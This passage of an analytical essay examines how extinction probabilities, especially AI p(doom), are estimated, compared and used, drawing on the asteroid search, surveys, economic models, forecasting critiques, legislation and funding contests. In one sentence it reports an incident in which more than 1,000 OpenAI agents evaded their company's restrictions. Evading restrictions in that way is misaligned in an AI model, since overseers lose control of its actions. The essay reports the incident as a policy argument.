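The strongest evidence from questions about extinction itself comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. The median estimate was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the first estimate implies an expected loss of about 410 million lives, and the second about 550 lives. A government guided by the public's estimate could treat extinction as its most urgent problem or as less important than road accidents in a small country, depending on which form the survey used.

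One explanation is that people asked for a percentage expect to answer with a number between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1 percent, the smallest whole number in that range, which is 150,000 times the median in the group asked for odds. Odds make it easy to write a very small probability without counting zeros after a decimal point.

But the people who answered in odds had also seen examples of very unlikely events, so the result doesn't show whether the format or the examples mattered. One reader of the institute's announcement expected the effect to persist with few examples, because people meet odds mainly in connection with rare events such as winning a lottery. Another thought the examples caused most of the effect, and proposed a test in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing that the lifetime risk of death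 by lightning is 0.0003 percent, while others would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team and that researchers have hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities.

That gap matters for experts too. The reader who stressed the format pointed out that its effect could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters than among the public and still change the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand. This is only a possibility, but nobody has ruled it out.

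Getting a similar answer in another survey doesn't show that an estimate is reliable. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports an online survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction were 1 percent within 50 years, 5 percent within 100 and 20 percent within 500. The last two figures are roughly consistent, since a constant risk of 5 percent per century adds up to 23 percent over five centuries. The respondents were fairly confident in their answers. People can evidently give confident and fairly consistent estimates of a risk even if asking the question differently would have produced a vastly different number.

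Both "1 in X" odds and percentages can also be hard for readers to interpret. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. It also says that percentages below 1 percent are awkward because they need decimals. Many extinction estimates are that small. The paper recommends giving the same figure in more than one form, such as 5 percent and 5 out of every 100.

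### Distrust of numbers, and the trouble with words

Some people react to numbers with suspicion. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which the government gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25 and 49 percent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In one of the studies, about a third thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40 percent didn't believe the government was telling the truth. Kerr and colleagues also cite a Covid-19 study that conflicts with their own result. In that study, people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future deaths than after seeing a single figure.

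A forecaster could avoid these reactions by using words such as "unlikely", but people can mean very different probabilities by the same words. In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to report that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When the CIA analyst Sherman Kent later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent later surveyed 23 intelligence officers, who gave different numerical values to the probability words common in their reports, according to *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022). Ordinary readers also interpret such words differently. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) asked people to place 29 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and says the spread in their answers could lead to miscommunication. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* notes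 that giving a number or range with a phrase can help people reason about probabilities.

Numerical estimates can show disagreement about AI risk that words would mostly hide. In the 2023 project that brought skeptics and concerned people together, the skeptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group with 20 percent. Both groups could have signed a statement calling the catastrophe unlikely, and a reader would not have known that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

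## When does a rough model improve a decision?

In the early 1990s, a rough estimate of the danger from asteroids led to a cheap search that has since ruled out most of that danger. The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the estimate in *Nature* in 1994. A related book chapter, *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), gives the full calculation.

### From craters on the Moon to 3,000 deaths a year

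The calculation starts with how often objects of different sizes hit the Earth, which astronomers worked out from craters on the Moon. It then converts size into energy. A typical asteroid arrives at about 20 kilometers per second, and at that speed rock carries roughly 50 times as much energy as the same mass of TNT.

The remaining input is the energy at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe, which Chapman and Morrison defined as killing more than a quarter of humanity. Most victims would starve, because dust in the stratosphere would cool the ground and ruin harvests. Morrison and colleagues put the threshold at about 500,000 megatons, the energy of a stony asteroid roughly 1.6 kilometers wide. An impact at least that large happens about once in 500,000 years. If it killed 1.5 billion people, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year, and each person's annual risk would be about 1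 in 2 million.

| Impact | Average interval | Deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia | A few centuries | 14,000 | Tens |
| At the threshold for global catastrophe | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | 50 |

The average is highest near the threshold, so that was the best size to start looking for. An impact of that size would not threaten the human species. Morrison and colleagues put the chance that a large comet would cause human extinction below 1 in 100 million a year.

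The threshold was the weakest input. Morrison and colleagues allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which put a person's lifetime risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### How the search changed the estimate

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometer within ten years. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison 2005) reports that NASA spent about $3 million a year on the search. NASA's earlier *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* had estimated that about 2,000 such asteroids existed and that astronomers had found only 7 percent of them.

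The search soon showed that 2,000 was too high. In January 2000, NASA JPL's *Asteroid population count slashed* gave a new estimate of 500 to 1,000. A later estimate based on space telescope data was 981, and The Planetary Society's *WISE's near-Earth asteroid survey* reports that astronomers had already found 911 of them, or 93 percent.

The estimated risk also falls whenever astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit and find that it will miss us. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street, which tells you whether to step out but doesn't move the cars. By 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85 percent of the large objects, and none of those threatened the Earth within the next century.

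Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* gives the remaining risk as 91 deaths a year. Removing 85 percent of the original 3,000 deaths a year would leave about 450. Some of the further drop comes from the lower count and from revised estimates of the damage. The largest asteroids are also the easiest to find. When astronomers had found nearly 60 percent of asteroids over 1 kilometer, they had found more than 70 percent of those over 2 kilometers and all of those over 5 kilometers, roughly the size that might cause extinction.

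This problem suited a rough model unusually well. Astronomers had measured the impact rate and could calculate an orbit decades ahead. The search was cheap, and it also tested the model, because counting asteroids would show whether the assumed number was right. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro argued in the 1990s that refining the estimate was "well worth doing" for so little money. The threshold remained a guess, and in 2010 the National Research Council still had only very crude estimates of it, but the search made sense for any threshold in the plausible range.

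The average of 3,000 deaths a year was good enough to justify the search, but it is easy to misread because the true number is zero in nearly every year. Boslough (2019) calls such averages easy to estimate but "both flawed and confusing". Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* compares the 91 asteroid deaths a year with the World Health Organization's 150,000 from climate change, which leaves out the chance of losing more than a billion people at once. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) also makes a confusing comparison, finding that an asteroid over 140 meters is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. This compares a risk to the whole planet with a risk to one individual, so it doesn't show that asteroids are the greater danger to anybody.

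### Does splitting a question into parts help?

The asteroid estimate combined parts that scientists had mostly measured. Psychologists have tested whether splitting a question also helps when people have to guess every part.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer problems either whole or broken into parts. People who worked through the parts made better judgments, especially on subjects they knew little about.

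In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that splitting a problem into parts and multiplying the separate estimates improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems, and splitting again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

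Splitting an estimate into factors helps only if the errors in the factors combine to less than the error in a direct guess. Suppose a person typically misjudges each of four factors by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. That is much more accurate than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 100, but less accurate than one that is within 50 percent. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

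Questions about extinction seem extreme and uncertain enough that splitting the estimate into parts would help. However, the experiments used quantities whose true values the researchers could look up. The parts of an extinction model are mostly probabilities of events that have never happened, and errors in them tend to go in the same direction. The experiments therefore give some support to writing out the steps, but they don't show that the resulting probability is accurate.

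### Decisions that survive a bad estimate

A decision-maker often needs to know only whether a risk is above or below a certain level. The break-even probability is the level at which acting is worth exactly what it costs:

break-even probability = cost of acting / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk that acting removes)

The search for large asteroids cost about $30 million over ten years. Suppose we value each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, and expect the search to prevent half of the catastrophic impacts in the next century by giving people time to deflect the asteroid. An impact would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $1.5 quadrillion. The search then breaks even if the probability of an impact is $30 million divided by $750 trillion (half that loss), or 1 in 25 million per century.

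One impact in 500,000 years is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, which is 5,000 times the break-even probability. The search would be worthwhile even if this estimate were ten times too high. Including a deflection mission barely changes the result, because even a $10 billion mission with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being needed adds only $2 million to the expected cost.

The same method gives a less certain answer for smaller asteroids. Open Philanthropy describes a plan by the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit, to launch a $450 million satellite that would find 90 percent of asteroids over 140 meters. Morrison estimated that asteroids under a kilometer kill a few dozen people a year on average. The table uses 30, and again assumes that each life is worth $1 million and that the project would prevent half the deaths over a century.

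| | Search for large asteroids | Satellite for smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 million | $450 million |
| Estimated deaths per year | 3,000 | 30 |
| Deaths per year needed to break even | 0.6 | 9 |
| Hundredfold range around the estimate | 300 to 30,000 | 3 to 300 |
| Worth doing? | Yes, throughout the range | Only if the true figure is above 9 |

The decision about the satellite changes within the hundredfold range. Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth* reports that a later survey cut the estimated number of mid-size asteroids from 35,000 to about 19,500. A proportional cut would lower the 30 deaths to about 17, which is still above break-even, but halving that number would bring it below.

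The value placed on a life matters just as much. At $10 million per life, the satellite breaks even at 0.9 deaths a year and is worthwhile throughout the range. People with different estimates of the asteroid risk might then agree to build it. Others might disagree about building it because they value lives differently, even if they share the same estimate of the risk.

In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 140 meters by 2020 but, according to the National Research Council, approved no new funding for the search. NASA later reported that it had found just under 8,000 of an expected 25,000 and would miss the deadline.

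### When it is worth finding out more

The value of further information is how much it would improve the expected outcome of a decision. Suppose a funder thinks small asteroids kill an average of either 3 or 30 people a year, with equal odds. On the same assumptions as before, the satellite would lose $300 million in the first case and gain $1.05 billion in the second. Its expected gain is $375 million, so the funder should build it. A study that revealed the true figure beforehand would have a 50% chance of preventing the $300 million loss, so it would be worth up to $150 million.

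The funder should pay for the large-asteroid search anyway, so a more precise average would be worth almost nothing for that decision. Morrison makes the related point that the search is meant to find each asteroid and learn whether it is going to hit, not to improve the statistics. People would act differently if an asteroid were found on a collision course, but not if the average were revised from one impact in 500,000 years to one in 700,000.

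Sensitivity analysis helps identify which information to look for. For example, comparing the answers of two of Carlsmith's reviewers suggested looking into how hard it is to make AI safe rather than when it will arrive. That is useful to know even if both reviewers' final estimates were poor.

### How much risk would a planner accept from AI?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a break-even probability for AI. They imagine a planner who chooses between two futures on behalf of all humanity. In one, consumption keeps growing at 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy and consumption grows much faster, perhaps at 30 percent a year. But the AI's goals may conflict with human well-being, in which case everyone dies at once.

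The answer depends mainly on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total well-being can never pass a certain ceiling. A planner already close to that ceiling would gain little from vast wealth but could still lose almost everything.

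With 30 percent growth and future well-being discounted at 3 percent a year, the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty if risk aversion is 0.7. The highest acceptable risk is 45 percent if risk aversion is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5 (the value Growiec and Prettner prefer), and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about 40,000.

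The starting level of consumption also has a large effect, though Growiec and Prettner don't vary it. Their formula measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive. Their published results match the formula only if consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. That number looks like a yearly amount in dollars, which would mean a person could survive on one dollar a year. The table repeats their calculation with consumption starting at 50 times the minimum.

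| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk, starting at 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

A planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 who puts the risk at 3 percent would therefore refuse to build the AI under the published calculation but build it under the other. The conclusion that the AI must be almost completely safe depends on a starting level that few readers would think to question.

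The discount rate also leads to the strange result that the planner in the published calculation would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At 3 percent a year, well-being that far in the future counts for only 0.28 percent of its full value, so the planner treats losing everything after that date much like a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. Someone who thinks people born in 200 years matter as much as we do would reject both figures.

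Growiec and Prettner also show why p(doom) alone can't settle the decision. They split the risk into four probabilities: that the AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four to 50 percent gives a 19 percent chance of doom and a 6 percent chance of the good outcome, in which AI takes over and people prosper. Setting them to 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent, in that order, gives a similar chance of doom, 15 percent, but a 65 percent chance of the good outcome.

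Growiec and Prettner's estimate of what people should pay for safety is less sensitive to assumptions. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Starting at 50 times the minimum lowers this only to 75 percent. They compare such figures with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and conclude that the underinvestment is "colossal".

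However, 87.5 percent is the price of removing the whole risk for certain, which nobody can offer. A funder needs to know how much risk the next billion dollars would remove. If we value the 8.2 billion people alive today at $1 million each and ignore future generations, a billion dollars is well spent if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 8 million. That is a very low bar, but nobody has measured the effect of any safety project on the probability of extinction, and a project that sped up dangerous AI could increase it.

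### AI risk models with parts that people can check

Researchers at the organization SaferAI have tried to build models from smaller, more measurable parts. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a larger field of risks, such as one kind of cyberattack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
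3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose evidence of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a test.
5. Ask experts how much a system with that score would change each number.
6. Combine the answers by drawing from each expert's range at random, many times.

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $60 million. The full method also gives the spread around this average, so a company or regulator can estimate how likely the damage is to exceed some limit.

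Murray and colleagues have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. These are frequent, so if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers will know something is wrong. But there is still little data on harm traceable to AI, and the link between a test score and a successful attack comes from expert judgment. Murray and colleagues also explored using language models as estimators, because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant danger.

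They also intend the method for loss of control over AI, but that use would be much harder to check. This risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is nothing to measure in the third step. Murray and colleagues mention the American aviation rule that a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airlines have long records of how planes and their parts fail, but there are no comparable records for loss of control over AI.

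An expert can also estimate every listed scenario well and still miss the one that happens, as people did when a fault tree left out the car's battery. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. The groups would repeat this regularly, so that more possible disasters would be imagined before they happened.

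They take American terrorism insurance as their model. In 2024 a federal program asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. No such attack had happened, but insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that the process would give better estimates than relying only on past disasters, under assumptions about what it costs. They have not yet shown that it works with real underwriters and AI scenarios. The Atlanta exercise also supports only half of the proposal, because the question they quote is about the losses if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should help, since writers who have spent weeks on a vivid story may find it too plausible, but the underwriters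 would have no claims history to set a probability from.

A map of possible disasters can be useful without any probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* traces how a failure might spread, which safeguards would have to fail, and what might prevent recovery, without estimating the chance of extinction. Blocking a necessary step on one route to extinction makes that route less likely, whatever its original probability. But the map doesn't show whether the same money would be better spent on blocking another route.

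The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees address the value of information more directly. Experts name events in the next few years that would change their estimate of the probability of a distant catastrophe, and arrange them as branches. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event, and of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. This produces a list of questions worth watching, though the probabilities are still judgments.

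Such a question can matter even if the answer doesn't bring two sides together. In the example from the institute's 2023 project, a warning sign would raise a skeptic's estimate from 1 percent to 3.4, and its absence would lower it to 0.4. If a costly measure has a break-even probability of 2 percent, the answer would determine whether a government should go ahead. If a cheap measure breaks even at 0.1 percent, the government should act without waiting for the answer, because both possible estimates are above that threshold.

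## Have such numbers distorted policy and research?

A break-even probability does not help someone who thinks rough probabilities are worthless or harmful. The novelist Michael Crichton took that view in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He argued that the Drake equation taught scientists to tolerate guesses that look like science, and that this led first to claims about nuclear winter and then to claims about global warming.

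### From the Drake equation to the climate

Crichton said that nobody can know the terms of the Drake equation, and that the guesses people fill in are "merely expressions of prejudice". Because the answer can then be anything from zero to billions, he thought the equation was meaningless. He wrote out a similar product for nuclear winter, with terms ranging from the number of warheads to how long particles stay in the air, and said that nobody could determine any of those either. By October 2004 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives had put the lecture on its website.

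Crichton was right about four of Drake's seven factors, but astronomers could study the other three, and by 2003 they had found about a hundred planets around other stars. A wide range of answers can also be informative. Sandberg and colleagues used that range to show that an empty galaxy should surprise nobody. Crichton's criticism does apply to anyone who quotes a single value of N with confidence. But high values of N did little to secure lasting public funding, since Congress cut off NASA's searches more than once.

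The nuclear winter formula is a weaker example. The number of warheads depends on the scenario chosen, and researchers had some data on the fuel in cities and the smoke from fires. Crichton's version is about dust, although smoke caused most of the cooling in the 1983 calculation. He also described the 35 °C drop as global, but it applied to land on a planet without oceans.

Crichton's complaint about the publicity is stronger. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson calling the work "absolutely atrocious" science and asking who wants to be accused of favoring nuclear war. If many physicists kept quiet for that reason, the cause did distort research for a while. But Crichton concluded that nobody dares to criticize a thesis with a catchy name and a good cause, even though he had just named several critics. Thompson and Schneider also published their much milder estimate within three years.

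Crichton's extension of the argument to climate science has fared worst. He asked why anyone would believe a forecast for 2100 when nobody believes a weather forecast twelve hours ahead. But climate models predict averages, which can be easier to predict than single events. An insurer can predict roughly how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. In 2001 the United Nations climate panel thought that human activity would probably warm the world by 0.1 to 0.2 °C per decade over the next few decades, and the world has since warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade or slightly more.

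Crichton went wrong by judging the science from how its supporters behaved. He saw press conferences, appeals to consensus and hostility to skeptics in each case, but none of these shows whether anyone has measured the inputs. The same reasoning led him to dismiss the evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, which the US Surgeon General had accepted in 1986.

His proposed remedy was better than his diagnosis of the problem. He wanted one group to build a model and another to check it, with several teams working on each question and none of them knowing who was funding the work. In 2025 the National Academies proposed that different groups run their nuclear winter models on the same cases, which would achieve part of this.

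### Two forecasters who are hard to tell apart

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower and more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on these estimates, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies using such estimates privately.

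A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, but extinction by AI has none. A good theory could also justify one. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers have a good theory for asteroids, but nobody has one for how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

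In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment about scoring forecasters' records, F is a perfect forecaster, and G is equally well informed but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The figure of a hundred million forecasts assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, and that the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up one in 100 of the events forecast. F scores very slightly higher than G when such an event doesn't happen and much lower when it does. On average, F gains about 0.0025 points over G on each of these events, or about 0.000025 points per forecast overall.

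Luck matters far more than this, because a single score typically differs from the average by about 0.5 points. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Reducing it to the size of F's advantage takes

(0.5 / 0.000025)² = 400 million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor give only a round order of magnitude. By direct calculation, F and G must each make about two billion forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic rule. If the lowest value G will state is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, which is why the Brier rule needs about a trillion.

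However, the result depends on F and G forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a probability below 1 percent, one or two thousand would be enough. Large errors can be detected with even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but the forecaster's numbers imply only a 5 percent chance of that.

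Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they write that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". But we don't have 300 events comparable to extinction by AI, and someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures may have no special insight into it. This lack of similar cases supports their conclusion better than the figure of a hundred million does.

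They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment within the AI safety community. Less convincingly, they expect unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best expected score under this rule by stating the average of the range. Someone who finds 10 percent and one in a million equally plausible should say 5 percent, which is also the right probability to use for a bet.

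### What the replies establish

A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide what to do. If a measure breaks even at a risk of 2 percent, a government that rejects it solely on expected costs and benefits is treating the risk as lower than 2 percent. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid judging the risk at all, but it adds no support for a forecaster's estimate of 5 percent. A government could also reject the measure on Narayanan and Kapoor's ground that it can't justify the restriction to the people it would burden.

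Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay shows how hard it is to do without numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a limit for optimism of about 0.015 percent, or 1 in 7,000.

Uncertainty also undermines confident dismissal. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, which published the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. His objection holds against that claim, which they left for a later essay to defend. Englander acknowledges that it doesn't show restrictions are wise. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if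 the risk is negligible, and Englander adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another argument for stating probabilities is that other people can hold the forecaster to them. This works well for events that happen soon, even unusual ones. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept the argument for AI milestones, if they are well defined. They agreed with a 96 percent forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. For extinction, a published number lets critics see when a forecaster has changed their mind, but nobody will ever be able to tell from the outcome who was right.

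A reader of the essay raised a problem that these replies don't address. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, but p(doom) already includes the forecaster's guess about what people will do. Someone might give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, and a government would be wrong to take that figure as a reason not to regulate. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating how often asteroids would hit if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy.

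### How politicians have used the figures

A politician can quote a number without relying on it. One test of reliance is whether a different number would have changed the decision.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, opens with findings that list ten statements and actions by prominent people. One is the statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping us out. Six of the others are about machines replacing workers.

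The bill would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment. These provisions could have stayed the same if Hinton had put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent instead of 10 to 20 percent. The bill would also record the figure only as Hinton's statement, not as a finding by Congress. According to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

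Sanders used the figure again at a public discussion with two Chinese experts, which the newsletter Pekingnology transcribed, and asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to Sanders's approach, arguing that the real danger was letting another country set the global standard, an objection that does not depend on how high the risk is.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far more drastic bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new regulator has set rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, contains no probability of extinction. It relies on recent incidents, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents evaded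 the company's restrictions, and on AI companies' earlier promises to stop if their systems became unsafe.

Other campaigns have also used no figure. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but put no number on that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause until OpenAI adopts safety measures that the company has said are needed. The plaintiff alleges public nuisance and foreseeable harm from defective design.

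The figures have had a clearer effect on news coverage. In September 2026 a journalist on a program carried by the public broadcaster TPT reported that one of Anthropic's top scientists put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger became national news, and that many people treated it as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear before it went public.

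Such coverage can make the estimates look more comparable than they are. Axios set Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction beside the 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The highest estimate it cites is 99.99 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

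Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The moratorium bill fits that description well. Hinton's figure may have helped persuade Sanders to act, but Sanders had many other reasons, and the bill doesn't show how much the figure mattered.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, the charitable fund whose contest Froolow entered, tied money to these probabilities more directly. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead and others there offered large prizes to anyone who could move the fund's estimates past set thresholds.

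| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop human-level AI by 2070, losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Human-level AI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The fund said that better answers would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. If the test is whether a different number would change the decision, this is the strongest evidence that an AI risk estimate was meant to guide funding. Yet the estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he said they did not rest on a detailed, well-confirmed model. The thresholds of 7 and 35 percent are about half and about double 15 percent. Carlsmith, whose probabilities Beckstead considered pretty reasonable,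 had admitted that his own estimates varied by more than that with his mood alone.

The organizers arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and award any prizes the fund had wrongly withheld, since entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. But FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy that November. The fund's staff resigned before anyone could find out whether a new estimate would have changed its spending, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

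Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. Its judges, all foundation employees, put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from about 5 to 50 percent if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The foundation was already funding work on AI risk despite this disagreement, so it evidently didn't need staff to agree on a figure before making grants. The spending may have seemed worthwhile at any estimate in that range, as with the search for large asteroids.

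The contest is also some evidence that such funders don't reward only alarm. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners out of 135 entries. At least four argued that the risk was lower than many people thought or criticized an argument that it was high. Froolow's essay won $25,000 despite the problem with its headline average. A foundation staff member later cautioned against thinking that the winning entries had greatly changed the judges' views.

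Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave much lower estimates than AI experts. The foundation considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In December 2022, before the institute published the results, the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. These payments show that the foundation took the forecasts seriously enough to fund more of them, but not that the superforecasters' low estimates reduced any grant for AI safety.

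### A reassuring number at NASA

Narayanan and Kapoor look only for reasons why estimates might be too high, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. Estimates that are too low can also do harm. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

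Estimates of failure caused by the main engines alone varied just as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

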